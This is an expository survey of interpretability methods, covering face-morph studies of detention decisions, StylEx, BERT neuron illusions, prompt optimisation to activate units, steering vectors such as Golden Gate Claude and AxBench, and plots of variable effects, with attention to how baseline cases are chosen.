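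They instead trained a new detention network on matched cases, pairing each detained person with a released person who had the same grooming and skin tone. Grooming is similar in both groups, so it doesn't help the network predict detention, and morphs that follow the network's gradient should mostly leave grooming unchanged. The match wasn't perfect, since some of the new morphs still show slight differences in grooming and perhaps in age.

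Fifty-two people looked at the new pairs, and about 22% of them described a wider, rounder or heavier face. The procedure could continue with a third trait, but each added trait would make it harder to find close matches on all the earlier ones.

### StylEx and one attribute at a time

*Explaining in Style* (2021) presents StylEx, a system that explains an image classifier by changing one coordinate of a generator at a time. Its developers at Google object to methods that turn one class smoothly into another, because these change every relevant attribute at once and make the finer ones hard to isolate. The same objection applies to the detention morphs, which depend on participants to pick out one trait from several that change together.

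StylEx also deals with details that an ordinary generator leaves out. A GAN trained on photographs of retinas may never learn to generate the signs of a particular disease, so moving through its latent space could not show whether a classifier uses them. Ludwig and Mullainathan acknowledge that their morphs can also show only traits that their generator can produce.

StylEx therefore trains the generator with the classifier C in the loop. An encoder E turns a photograph x into latent numbers, and the generator rebuilds the photograph from these and the classifier's output:

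x' = G(E(x), C(x))

The training loss combines the usual GAN objective, a penalty for poor reconstruction, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence between C(x') and C(x), the classifier's outputs for the copy and the original. The divergence is large when these outputs differ greatly, so the generator has to reproduce whatever details the classifier uses.

The second stage searches the coordinates that control the generator's layers for ones that affect the classifier's output. To explain "cat", for example, the program takes images that the classifier does not label as cats. It moves each coordinate up and down on every image and records the change in the "cat" logit. It keeps the coordinate and direction with the largest average increase, ignoring any coordinate that raises the logit both ways. It then removes the images on which this change had a large effect and repeats the search on the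 rest. The attributes found this way for cats and dogs include eye shape, an open or closed mouth, and pointed or drooping ears.

StylEx measures how much each attribute changes the classifier's output, whereas the detention morphs need a separate analysis to work out how much each trait contributes. In both cases, a viewer chooses the name for what changes in the images. If a coordinate makes the pupils larger and the fur slightly darker, the measured effect is that of both changes together, so a viewer who names it "larger pupils" may be crediting the wrong change.

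*Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023) applies StylEx to classifiers that predict characteristics such as race, sex and raised blood pressure from photographs of the outside of the eye, images of the retina and chest X-rays. A panel of technical, medical and social experts then examined each attribute and discussed what might explain it. The paper reports associations that neither technical nor clinical experts would likely have found alone.

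Expert panels suit medical images because online workers know few words for describing changes in a retina. But discussion makes the panel members' answers less independent, since one confident member can persuade the others. The panel's agreed interpretation still needs a test like the one for grooming, in which other doctors score unaltered images for the proposed sign.

### When a plausible name is wrong

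A generator can add changes that have no effect on the predictor. Because the generator learned from photographs in which traits go together, making a face heavier might also make it look older. Other image models add unrequested changes for different reasons. In *Physiognomy Revisited* (2026), researchers used an image-editing model to make people in photographs look innocent or criminal, and a classifier could then tell the two sets of pictures apart with about 97% accuracy. The model had been adding police placards, written labels and mugshot backgrounds to the "criminal" pictures, which could explain the accuracy even if the faces had not changed. The prompt also named an identity for the person to take on. The model refused 79% of requests to make someone look Black and criminal, compared with 17% for Black and innocent, so refusals also changed which pictures were left to compare. The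 researchers then rewrote the prompt to forbid text, placards and mugshot framing.

Scoring real photographs protects against some of these errors. If a generator adds a change unrelated to the predictor or the training photographs, scores for that trait should not correlate with the predictions. The test is much weaker when the added change accompanies the real cause in photographs. Suppose the network responds only to jaw width, and the generator adds a double chin because wide jaws and double chins often occur together. Participants might name the double chin, and scores for it would still correlate with the predictions.

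The procedure also depends on participants putting the difference into words, so Ludwig and Mullainathan accept that it can't produce a concept that people don't yet understand. "Well-groomed" is a broad category, which the research assistants assembled from comments about shaving, hair and cleanliness. The network might respond strongly to one of these and not at all to the others.

A correctly named trait may also stand in for something else. Poor grooming could be a sign of poverty, drug use or mental illness, and judges might be responding to those. The economists had people rate the mug shots for mental health and social status, and used drug arrests as a sign of drug use. After they controlled for these measures, grooming and heavy-facedness were still related to both the predictions and the real decisions. However, a stranger's impression from a photograph is a poor measure of mental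 health, so this doesn't rule out the explanation.

They also considered whether the face is a proxy for the risk that judges are supposed to assess. The detention rate rose by 0.61 for each one-unit rise in predicted rearrest risk, and by 0.70 for each one-unit rise in the face prediction. If judges used faces only as a sign of risk, one unit of the face prediction would correspond to 0.70/0.61, or about 1.14, units of risk. Among released defendants, it corresponded to only 0.61 units. The economists tentatively conclude that judges are making an error. They note that the data cover rearrests only of people whom judges released, and that police may respond to faces too when deciding whom to arrest.

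To test for a causal effect, they showed online participants pairs of synthetic defendants with randomly assigned charges and criminal records. They also randomly morphed the faces to look better or worse groomed, or more or less heavy-faced. Participants were more likely to detain the worse-groomed and less heavy-faced defendants. Because the morphs were assigned at random, something in them caused the difference, but that could include anything else the generator changed along with grooming. The participants were also not judges. One of the field experiments the economists suggest would avoid the generator by changing real defendants' grooming before their hearings.

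## Showing a dimension of a language model in text

Ludwig and Mullainathan could move a face towards detention in hundreds of small steps because a picture is still a picture after every pixel changes slightly. Text can't be changed this gradually, because a language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. No token lies a tenth of the way from "cat" to "dog", so nobody can write a series of sentences that differ as little as neighbouring faces in a traversal.

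The numbers inside the model do change smoothly. The model turns each token into a list of numbers, and every layer updates these lists. But a change to them only reaches the reader through the model's choice of words. Suppose a model is about to write either "road" or "bridge", the logit for "road" is 2 points higher, and each step along some direction raises the logit for "bridge" by half a point:

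| Steps along the direction | Probability of "bridge" | More likely word |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | road |
| 2 | 27% | road |
| 4 | 50% | tie |
| 6 | 73% | bridge |

If the model always writes the more likely word, the text stays the same until the fourth step and then changes abruptly. Every later word depends on the word chosen, so the texts before and after the switch may have little in common from that point on. For this reason, researchers have instead collected sentences that activate a unit, searched for a prompt that activates it more, or changed the unit and read what the model writes.

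### Sentences from a corpus

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked for the meanings of neurons in BERT, an early language model. They represented each sentence by the 768 numbers that BERT's last layer outputs for a marker at the start of the sentence. For each of these numbers, they read the ten sentences that gave it the highest value.

Neuron 221 seemed easy to interpret on questions from the website Quora, where its top sentences were about the meaning of songs. On passages from Wikipedia, its top sentences began with a date and reported an event, such as an RAF pilot ramming a German bomber. In a collection of novels, they described characters taking something out of a pocket, a coat or a briefcase. A researcher with only one of these collections would have confidently given the neuron a name that didn't fit the other two.

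Bolukbasi and colleagues had two annotators look for a shared pattern in each set of ten sentences, without knowing how the set had been chosen. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets from neurons and 14% of the sets of random sentences. The average neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns across four corpora.

They also tried random directions through the 768 numbers, and both annotators found a pattern in 82% of those sets of sentences. A random direction is just as likely as a neuron to show a clear pattern among its top sentences, so such a pattern is poor evidence that the neuron has a particular function.

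Bolukbasi and colleagues explain this by the way BERT places similar sentences close together, with each corpus in its own region. The sentences farthest along any direction in a corpus therefore tend to form a cluster of similar sentences, and the cluster differs from corpus to corpus. This means we can't infer what a direction represents just from what the sentences at its far end in one corpus have in common.

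Outlier sentences contribute to the effect. The 1% of Quora sentences furthest from the rest take up 48% of top-ten places, but the illusion persists without them. Some of the patterns may also come from the annotators, since one averaged 0.56 patterns per set and another 1.6.

### Sampling the whole range

The top ten sentences for a direction are a tiny part of a corpus of 200,000, and they can hide what the direction tracks. If a direction combines ten concepts, its top ten might contain one sentence for each, and a reader would see no pattern.

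Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore sorted every sentence by activation, divided the sentences into five equal groups, and counted how often each word appeared in each group. For example, the word "quick" becomes steadily rarer in Quora questions as neuron 275's activation rises. A word's five counts can fall in 120 orders, only two of which steadily rise or fall, so chance alone would produce a steady trend 1.7% of the time. Within a single corpus, between 23% and 30% of neuron-word pairs showed a steady trend.

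Only 1.9% of neuron-word pairings had a steady trend in all four corpora, but that is far above chance. The chance rate is 1/60, or 1.7%, for one corpus and (1/60)⁴, or less than one in ten million, for four independent corpora. With 768 neurons and 915 words, 1.9% is about 13,000 pairings, so some directions seem to have a meaning that holds across corpora. The words with the most steady trends were common ones such as "can", "is" and "are", which a person reading ten questions about songs would hardly notice.

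Word counts can only find concepts with characteristic words, so they would miss something like sarcasm. Reading sentences from each of the five groups would help find such concepts, and would at least show whether the label suggested by the top ten still fits the lower groups. Bolukbasi and colleagues also recommend checking every interpretation on more than one corpus.

### Writing a prompt that activates a unit

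A corpus may not contain the text that activates a unit most. With images, a researcher can construct a strongly activating input by adjusting the pixels along the gradient. Adjusting the list of numbers that represents a token in the same way usually produces a list that matches no real token, and replacing it with the nearest real token can lose most of the activation. *Fluent dreaming for language models* (Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar, 2024) searches over real tokens instead.

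A prompt of 12 tokens from a list of 50,000 can take about 2 × 10⁵⁶ forms, and most of them are gibberish. They therefore maximise the activation f(t) of a prompt t minus a penalty for unlikely text:

L_λ(t) = f(t) − (λ/n) · Σ_i H(m(t_≤i), t_{i+1})

Here m(t_≤i) is the language model's prediction after reading the first i tokens, and H is the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. The sum divided by n, the number of tokens, is the average surprise per token, and the exponential of this average is the perplexity. A perplexity of 50 means that the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 50 equally likely tokens.

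The search begins with random prompts. The program uses the gradient to estimate roughly how much each replacement token would help, and keeps the 512 most promising tokens for each position. It then makes 32 copies of each prompt with one token replaced, measures them directly, and keeps the best. It stops after 300 rounds, which take about 200 seconds.

No single λ suits every unit, so the program maintains eight prompts with values of λ from 0.1 to 10. Here are four of the results for one neuron in layer 17 of the model Pythia-12B:

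| Activation | Perplexity | Prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 0.13 | 30 | STV is the best format on TV, the radio and |
| 2.10 | 49 | OPLE TODAY is the newest hit on TV, streaming online and |
| 3.03 | 94 | Theater® is the interactive hit on TV, streaming online or |
| 3.54 | 3,595 | UCLA section, The CW incarnate ABC form currently 24 USA |

The average surprise is the logarithm of the perplexity, or 4.54 for the third prompt and 8.19 for the fourth. With λ = 0.1, the third scores 3.03 − 0.45 = 2.58 and the fourth scores 3.54 − 0.82 = 2.72, so the gibberish scores higher. With λ = 1, they score −1.51 and −4.65, so the readable prompt scores much higher. The order switches at a λ of about 0.14. Ordinary text passages of this length have a perplexity of about 40, and anything up to about 365 is within two standard deviations of the average, so only the last prompt is clearly off-distribution.

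A neuron in layer 10 is a better example of what the method can find. It responds to "for example", "i.e.", the Spanish "ejemplo", and misspellings such as "exmaple", which would be hard to find in a corpus. Combining several of these raises the activation further, which Thompson and colleagues take as a sign that the neuron detects several phrases separately.

Almost every prompt with an activation above 5 contained a phrase of this kind. Many other prompts activated the neuron below 5, so the label "example neuron" describes only the upper part of its range. The highest activation also depended on the random starting prompt. It varied from 2.4 to 10.2 across 60 runs, so a researcher who stopped after one poor run might have missed the pattern.

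They also compared their method with a search through 100 million tokens of ordinary text, using random directions as targets. With no limit on perplexity, the optimised prompts reached higher activations than the corpus search. When the prompts had to be about as fluent as ordinary text, the corpus search did slightly better. The method's main advantage is therefore in finding unusual text, which is more useful for discovering unexpected behaviour than for learning how a unit normally responds.

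### Whether the prompt needs to be fluent

The penalty for unlikely text, like a learned image prior, is meant to keep the result readable. Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, doubt that it helps. They tested their own method on features from sparse autoencoders in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. The method builds prompts from likely continuations, then improves several separate groups of them so that one early success doesn't displace the rest. It reached a higher activation than the 2024 method on 78.6% of 486 features.

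Three raters, one of them an author, then scored prompts for 60 features on a scale from 1 (no discernible pattern) to 5 (obvious and matching the corpus examples). Adding a fluency penalty to an older search method did not significantly change the scores, while stronger penalties lowered the activation. Among the older method's prompts, those that activated the feature more tended to be easier to interpret, with a correlation of 0.645.

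The raters saw an explanation of each feature and its top corpus examples alongside the prompts, so their scores measure how easily someone can recognise a known pattern in a jumble of tokens. Fluency might help more with the harder task of working out an unknown pattern.

Cardoso and colleagues also searched for prompts that activate two features at once. For a feature that responds to Marvel films and another that responds to magnets, the result included "Stark magnet", after the character Tony Stark. The search only works when the two patterns can occur together.

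### Steering as a slider

To see what a dimension does to the output, a researcher can change the model's activations while it writes:

h' = h + αv

h is the list of numbers at some layer, v is the direction, and α is the slider's position. This is steering, and it is the same sum that moves a face in a generator's latent space. The difference is that the viewer has to compare whole replies, which may share few words even when α changes only a little.

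The best-known example is from May 2024. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained sparse autoencoders on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized model. The largest had about 34 million features, although roughly 65% of them never became active in a test on ten million tokens. The autoencoder describes the model's activations as a sum:

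h ≈ b + Σ_i f_i(h) · v_i

f_i(h) is the activation of feature i, v_i is its direction, and b is a constant. Fewer than 300 features were active on a typical token. One of them was highly active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, and on pictures of it too, although the autoencoder had learned only from text.

To steer with this feature, Templeton and colleagues fixed its activation at a chosen value c instead of adding the same amount everywhere:

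h' = h + (c − f(h)) · v

Text that already activates the feature therefore gets a smaller push than text that doesn't. For the bridge they set c to ten times the highest activation found in their data. Anthropic then put a version of the steered model online for 24 hours. The announcement, Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, describes its replies to several requests, and the programmer Simon Willison, in a blog post also titled *Golden Gate Claude*, tried another:

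| Request | Reply with the bridge feature turned up |
|---|---|
| How to spend $10 | Drive across the Golden Gate Bridge and pay the toll |
| Write a love story | A car can't wait to cross its beloved bridge on a foggy day |
| Names for a pet pelican | "Golden Gate", for the bird's orange colour and "beautiful suspension cables" |

Each request is a baseline case, and the direction is the same in all three. The replies share only the bridge, so a viewer can name the dimension with some confidence. One reply would have been less convincing, because a feature for spending money on travel could also produce a suggestion to pay a toll. The choice of request also matters, because the steered and ordinary replies might have looked much the same if someone had asked for a description of San Francisco's most famous bridge.

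### Directions from contrasting examples

The bridge feature came from a search without labels. To steer towards a property they have already chosen, researchers usually collect text with the property (A) and text without it (B), run both through the model, and subtract the averages:

v = average of h over A − average of h over B

Persona vectors, which appeared in 2025, apply this idea to character traits. According to *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026), researchers build the directions from curated prompts or contrasting data, then use them to analyse or guide the model's behaviour. The paper uses a similar method for moral concepts.

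Yu and colleagues took their concepts from moral foundations theory, which divides people's moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. They collected about 200 short scenarios for each concern, and another 200 about social conventions for contrast. After subtracting the averages, they scaled every direction to length 1 so that a given α would be the same distance along each one.

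They measured the effect with a questionnaire about moral values. They averaged the possible ratings, weighted by the probability of each, instead of reading the single answer the model would write. This avoids the jump in the "road" and "bridge" example, because the probabilities change smoothly even when the most likely answer stays the same.

In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the score for care rose by 0.239 for each unit of α, compared with 0.191 for fairness, 0.187 for sanctity, 0.081 for loyalty and 0.041 for authority. The first three scores rose almost linearly. Yu and colleagues suggest that authority and loyalty rose so little because training had already taught the model to follow instructions and be helpful. Subtracting the model's activations for social conventions might then remove most of what makes those two directions effective. They acknowledge that they would need to compare the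 model with the version from before this training to confirm this.

They also steered with the ten sparse autoencoder features closest to each direction. In Llama, the slopes were higher, at 0.523 for care, 0.301 for loyalty and 0.234 for authority. In a second model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the original directions usually worked better. The size of the features' advantage in Llama is hard to judge because the researchers set their strength as a multiple of each feature's maximum activation. One unit on that scale may be a much larger push than one unit along a direction of length 1.

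Steering didn't meaningfully lower scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. This suggests that the model kept its knowledge, but MMLU doesn't test how well it writes. Yu and colleagues also say they didn't fully measure side effects such as bias or changes in which requests the model refuses.

### Steering compared with plain prompting

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested steering on open-ended writing. It used 500 concepts for each of four layers, two in Gemma-2-2B and two in Gemma-2-9B, and steered the models while they answered ordinary instructions. Another language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for how well it included the concept, followed the instruction and read as fluent text. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is 0 if any of them is 0, so an answer that mentions the concept constantly but ignores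 the instruction scores 0.

They tried 14 strengths for each concept, using half of the ten instructions to choose the best strength and the other half to test it. For comparison, they asked a language model to write a prompt requesting the concept and placed that prompt before the instruction. The table also shows how well each method detects a concept, measured as the probability that it ranks a text with the concept above a text without it.

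| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | 0.615 | not tested |
| Difference between averages | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature chosen for detection | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |

Plain prompting was far better than steering with any of these directions, so it is the more practical way to get a model to write about a subject such as bridges. A new method by Wu and colleagues, which trains one direction jointly for detection and steering, reached 0.543.

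However, prompting can't replace steering as a display. A prompt that asks for text about bridges shows that the model can write about them, but not which of its dimensions is involved. Still, the low steering scores suggest that a viewer who turns up a labelled feature will often see text that is broken, off the subject or unrelated to the label.

The labels may be partly to blame for the features' poor results. Wu and colleagues took their concepts from automatic descriptions of sparse autoencoder features, and such descriptions tend to name particular words and miss broader ideas. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) selected and labelled the features with a supervised procedure and came close to LoRA's performance on AxBench. LoRA scored well below prompting on average in the original comparison, so this result is stronger evidence for the features than for steering as a way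 to control a model.

### How far to push, and on which prompt

In AxBench, a larger α made the answers follow the instructions less well, whichever steering method produced the direction. The concept's rating mostly kept rising with α in the later layers, but in the earlier layers it rose at first and then fell, so increasing α eventually removed the concept the viewer was looking for. Long steps caused similar problems with the face sliders.

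The right strength also varies between prompts. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) reports that a direction's effect differs greatly between inputs and, for several concepts, fails to generalise across reasonable changes to the prompt.

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, made directions from seven types of prompt. All seven worked on average, but they often had the opposite of the intended effect on individual examples. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports this opposite effect for 3% to 50% of examples, depending on the dataset. At 50%, a viewer who tries one prompt is as likely to see the trait weaken as strengthen.

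An average can hide prompts on which steering has the opposite effect. If steering raises the score by 3 points on six prompts and lowers it by 1 point on four, the average is a gain of 1.4 points, but someone who tried only one of those four would conclude that the direction lowers the score.

Braun and colleagues found a way to predict the problem. Each contrasting pair of examples gives its own direction, from the activations without the behaviour to those with it. Steering worked better when these directions pointed the same way. When they point different ways, averaging them still gives a direction, but the model may have no single dimension for the behaviour.

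### A clear effect with an unclear meaning

A direction that reliably changes the output in the expected way may still track something else when nobody is steering. AxBench contains good evidence of this. A linear probe detected concepts as well as the difference between averages did, but steered less than half as well. Choosing sparse autoencoder features by how well they detect a concept raised their detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but left steering slightly worse. Haufe and colleagues used two sensors to show this distinction between what a dimension responds to and what it causes.

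The moral directions show the reverse problem. Yu and colleagues tested theirs on Reddit posts that people had labelled by moral concern. In Llama, the fairness direction barely separated posts about fairness from the rest, and in some layers it ranked them below the others. Yet it was the second most effective of the five directions at changing questionnaire answers. The researchers chose the best layer for steering separately, so the two results may come from different layers. Still, a viewer who saw only the questionnaire scores would have no reason to suspect that the direction separated the posts so poorly.

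Even the Golden Gate Bridge feature is less simple than the steered replies suggest. Templeton and colleagues had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well the feature's description matched the text that activated it, from 0 for irrelevant to 3 for a clean match. *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity* points out that at the feature's median activation, the text was rated irrelevant to the bridge. It argues that naming the feature after its strongest examples is like calling water "the drowning liquid". The steered replies were produced with the feature set to ten times its highest activation in ordinary text, so they don't show what it does at ordinary levels.

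## Where the baseline cases come from

Every traversal, slider, morph and steered reply starts from a case that somebody picked, and the viewer sees only what the dimension does to that case. For example, the steered version of Claude wrote about a car crossing its beloved bridge because somebody had asked for a love story. A good case has to be realistic, and its other properties have to allow the dimension to have an effect. Nobody has a general method for producing such cases, because the properties that matter are often still unidentified.

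### One dimension and three starting cases

Suppose a generator of portraits has a dimension z_1 that sets the position of a lamp, from −2 (far left) through 0 (straight ahead) to 2 (far right). Another dimension, z_2, makes the lamp dimmer or brighter than usual. Let f be the resulting change in how much brighter the right cheek is than the left:

f = z_1·z_2

A traversal of z_2 then gives these values, depending on where the lamp is in the starting portrait:

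| Lamp position z_1 | f at z_2 = −1 | f at z_2 = 0 | f at z_2 = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −2 | 0 | 2 |
| Average | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Someone who starts with the lamp on the right sees that moving z_2 brightens the right cheek relative to the left. The same movement does the opposite when the lamp is on the left, and doesn't change the difference in brightness between the cheeks when the lamp is in front. A viewer who saw only one of these portraits could describe it correctly but couldn't predict the effect on the other two. Averaging doesn't help, because the opposite effects cancel when lamps are as common on the left as on the right.

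This is an interaction, meaning the effect of one dimension depends on the value of another. The hand-written curve generator has a milder interaction between the height and frequency of its wave.

### Averages, single curves and small steps

Statisticians have the same problem with models that predict a number from a table of data. Friedman (2001), in *Greedy Function Approximation*, introduced a plot called partial dependence. To find the effect of z_2, a program takes n real cases, overwrites z_2 with the value v in all of them, and averages the model's outputs:

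PD(v) = (1/n) · Σ_k f(v, the other values of case k)

Repeating this for many values of v gives a curve. For the lamp, the curve is the flat bottom row of the table.

Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2015), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, left out the averaging and drew one line per case, called an individual conditional expectation curve. In the lamp example, some lines rise and others fall, and they cross at z_2 = 0, so the interaction is obvious. But the plot doesn't identify the cause. To find out that the rising lines belong to portraits lit from the right, someone has to colour the lines by lamp position or look at the portraits. A sheet of traversals with several starting cases is the same kind of display, with a row of pictures in place of each line.

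Both methods overwrite one value and keep the rest, which can produce impossible cases. If a model predicts house prices from floor area and number of rooms, partial dependence will use its prediction for a 30-square-metre flat with ten rooms, even though the training data contained no such flat.

*Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models* (Apley and Zhu, 2020) proposed accumulated local effects to avoid this. The method divides the range of z_2 into short intervals. For each interval, it takes only the cases whose real z_2 lies there, changes their z_2 from the lower edge to the upper edge, and averages the resulting changes in f. It then adds up these averages from the lowest interval to the highest. No case moves far from its real value, so the combinations remain plausible.

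If lamp position and brightness are independent, this curve is also flat, because the effects of left and right lamps cancel within every interval. If the two instead rise together, with z_1 = z_2 in every real portrait, the curve is U-shaped. Near z_2 = v, the lamp is also at v, so f changes by v for each unit of z_2. Adding up these changes gives v²/2, which is half a unit higher at z_2 = −1 and z_2 = 1 than at z_2 = 0. Partial dependence still gives a flat line, because it pairs every brightness with every lamp position, including pairs that never occur.

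Apley and Zhu also define a version for pairs of variables, which does show interactions. But a generator with 512 latent numbers has 130,816 pairs. The method needs a number to plot, and the average of a hundred different portraits is a blur, so a researcher would first have to choose something to measure in them. With accumulated local effects, the viewer also can't follow a single face from one end of the dimension to the other, which is the main attraction of a traversal.

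### What published papers do

Many papers on generators report their choice of starting case in a sentence or two, but few discuss it at length. Tu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Neighbor Embedding Variational Autoencoder*, trained VAEs with 32 latent dimensions on handwritten characters and set every dimension to zero except the one on display. Ngo, Laabid and colleagues (2022), in *The Transitive Information Theory and its Application to Deep Generative Models*, displayed their models once from encoded test images and once from random draws. Vemishetty and Arora (2025), in *Towards Evaluating Robustness of Prompt Adherence in Text to Image Models*, trained VAEs on pictures of simple shapes and set the length of each sweep from the data. Ross and colleagues made their traversals by overwriting one of the latent numbers of real examples.

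| Source | Values of the other dimensions | Sweep | What the choice can hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tu and colleagues | All zero | −10 to 10 in 100 points | Effects that need another dimension to be away from zero |
| Ngo and colleagues, encoded | Those of a random test image | 2.5 standard deviations each way | Effects that this image has no room for |
| Ngo and colleagues, sampled | A random draw, repeated until a "9" or a pair of trousers appears | Even steps | How many draws were unusable, and what happens to other digits and clothes |
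| Vemishetty and Arora | Fixed | 1.5 times the lowest and highest values in 128 images | Where the familiar range ends |
| Ross and colleagues | Those of five random real examples | Seven values from low to high | Whether the new combination ever occurs |

Setting all the other dimensions to zero makes the rows easy to compare because every row has the same starting case. In the lamp example, it also produces the only row in which nothing happens. But zero is an unusual point, since random draws from a Gaussian prior in 32 dimensions lie about 5.6 units from it.

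The sweep's range is a separate problem. Only about 30 of the 100 points between −10 and 10 are within 3 units of zero, where 99.7% of draws from a standard Gaussian land. The pictures from the other 70 points show how the decoder behaves far outside its training range.

Tu and colleagues also show that a row can be full of changes that the dimension didn't cause. Their decoder draws each picture pixel by pixel with random choices, so the same latent numbers can give different characters. In their ordinary VAE, only two of the 32 dimensions were very active, and the decoder largely ignored the rest. Sweeping an ignored dimension produced a row that looked like a set of random samples. A viewer who expects an inactive dimension to give identical pictures would think this one had a large effect. Drawing several pictures from the same latent numbers would reveal the mistake.

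Starting from an encoded test image guarantees that the row is based on a real example, as inversion does for photographs. The length of the sweep depends on which standard deviation the researcher uses. Ngo and colleagues describe sweeping around the chosen image's mean, so they presumably used the encoder's standard deviation for that image. This is close to 1 for useless dimensions and smaller for informative ones. A dimension with a standard deviation of 0.1 would move half a unit in total, compared with five units for a useless one, so the most informative dimensions could look the least active.

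When Ngo and colleagues started from random draws, they couldn't tell a model trained without labels which digit to produce, so they kept drawing until they saw a 9. This selects cases that the researchers can recognise. They also report rows from both kinds of starting case for CCVAE, a model trained with a few labelled digits. The rows that started from an encoded test image varied the style of a 9, while those that started from a sampled 9 turned into other digits at the ends. The sweeps may also have differed in length, so the starting cases might not fully explain the difference, but a reader shown only the rows from the test image would have a better opinion of the model.

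Vemishetty and Arora chose their range because some dimensions had standard deviations far below 1, so the usual sweep from −3 to 3 would have gone well beyond the values those dimensions normally take. Their rule adapts the range to each dimension but deliberately extends it past the data. If a dimension follows a standard Gaussian, the highest of 128 values is about 2.6 on average, and 1.5 times that is 3.9. Only about one image in 10,000 would have a value that far from zero in either direction. The row of images doesn't mark where the sweep goes beyond typical values.

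Ross and colleagues avoid extreme values by stopping at the outer percentiles of real data, and they start each row from a combination that occurred in the data. Changing one number can still turn that combination into an unrealistic one, as it does for the ten-room flat. They warn that a few random examples can be ambiguous if they resemble one another. They included a button for more examples to reduce this risk, but it helps only if the viewer suspects that something is missing.

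### Realism, variety, room and coverage

Starting cases have to be realistic, because a dimension's effect on a malformed face is weak evidence of its effect on ordinary faces. A model's ability to reconstruct real images is a poor guide to how realistic its random samples are. Ngo and colleagues trained a VAE with extra weight on accurate reconstruction. On coloured 3D shapes, it reconstructed test images better than an ordinary VAE did, but its random samples were much worse, with a Fréchet Inception Distance of 141 compared with 75. This distance measures how far the statistics of generated images are from those of real ones. They describe samples from such models as mixtures of details from several training images. For this model, encoded images would make far better starting cases than random draws.

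The set also needs variety, or the viewer will mistake a property of the examples for a property of the dimension. A second result from the same paper shows how much the selection matters. Ngo and colleagues first generated pictures from their model by reusing one set of factors, such as colours and shapes, in every batch. When they kept the same model but drew new factors for each batch, the distance between the generated and real pictures fell from 92 to 29.

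Each baseline case must leave the dimension room to move in both directions. A face with the broadest possible smile can show only what less smiling looks like, and a patient with dangerously high blood pressure is a poor starting point for showing an increase. Choosing cases near the middle of the range solves this problem for the dimension being shown, but it doesn't help with the dimensions it interacts with, as the example of the lamp in the middle position shows.

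Covering interactions is the hardest requirement. If a dimension has an effect in only one case out of ten, five random starting cases will all miss it 59% of the time (0.9^5 = 0.59). It takes 29 random cases to have a 95% chance of including at least one where the dimension has an effect, and if only one row out of 29 changes, it is easy to dismiss as a fault.

A researcher could choose one portrait lit from each side if they knew that z_1 was the position of the lamp, but z_1 is unlabelled too. To learn what it means, they have to traverse it from starting cases with different values of z_2, because at the lamp's usual brightness z_2 = 0 and moving the lamp doesn't change f either. Choosing cases to explain one dimension therefore requires knowing what the others mean, which nobody knows at the start.

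Trying every combination avoids the need for names but soon becomes impractical. With five dimensions and three settings for each, testing one dimension takes 81 starting cases, one for each combination of the other four (3^4). With twenty dimensions, it takes 3^19, or more than a billion.

Choosing baseline cases can be partly automated. A program could draw a thousand random cases, move the dimension by the same amount in each, and measure the change in the output. It could then show the viewer cases with very different changes, such as one portrait whose right cheek brightens and one whose left cheek does. The measure must distinguish these two changes, which a simple count of altered pixels would treat as equal. The viewer still has to work out what the two groups of portraits have in common. They can then give z_1 a provisional name, use that name to choose better cases for z_2, and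 return to z_1. This may improve both names, but a wrong first guess can survive because it determined which cases the viewer saw next.

### Combinations the generator has never met

A researcher who knew which combinations to show might still be unable to generate them. In *Lost in Latent Space*, Montero, Bowers and colleagues (2022) tested whether models with well-separated dimensions could handle new combinations of familiar properties. They trained the models on a task designed to encourage separation. Each model received two images and an instruction to replace one property of the first, such as position, with that of the second. The models they examined typically had disentanglement scores above 0.95 out of 1.

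Montero and colleagues left whole ranges of combinations out of the training data. In dSprites, for example, the training images showed squares only on the left and other shapes on both sides. When tested on squares on the right, the models typically put a shape in the correct place but produced the wrong one, such as an ellipse. For coloured 3D shapes, the training images included no blue or purple pills, and when tested on these, the models tended to reproduce the colour correctly but turn the pill into a sphere.

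If a decoder does the same during a traversal, a square that slides to the right will turn into an ellipse on the way. This change of shape could come from the gap in the model's training, even if the dimension separates position from shape perfectly on all the training data. A viewer would still conclude that the dimension controls both.

The encoders also failed, giving the unseen squares latent numbers that overlapped with those of training images. Montero and colleagues found the same kind of error when they trained encoders, without a decoder, to output the true factors directly. A researcher who encodes an unusual photograph may therefore start a traversal from latent numbers for a more ordinary one, so the reconstruction is worth checking first.

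The models did reproduce some unseen combinations correctly, such as pairings of floor colour and wall colour that had been left out of training. Montero and colleagues attribute the difference to which pixels each property affects. Floor colour and wall colour fill separate parts of the picture, so a model can learn each independently, but shape and position jointly determine the same pixels, so a model has to learn how they combine.

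They tried several alternatives to see whether something else was responsible. A decoder designed to handle position well worked when circles were missing from the middle of the image, but failed when there were two shapes and only squares were missing there. A model with separate discrete dimensions, which might suit shapes better, also failed. A model designed to learn how transformations combine failed too, although it handled the floor and wall colours.

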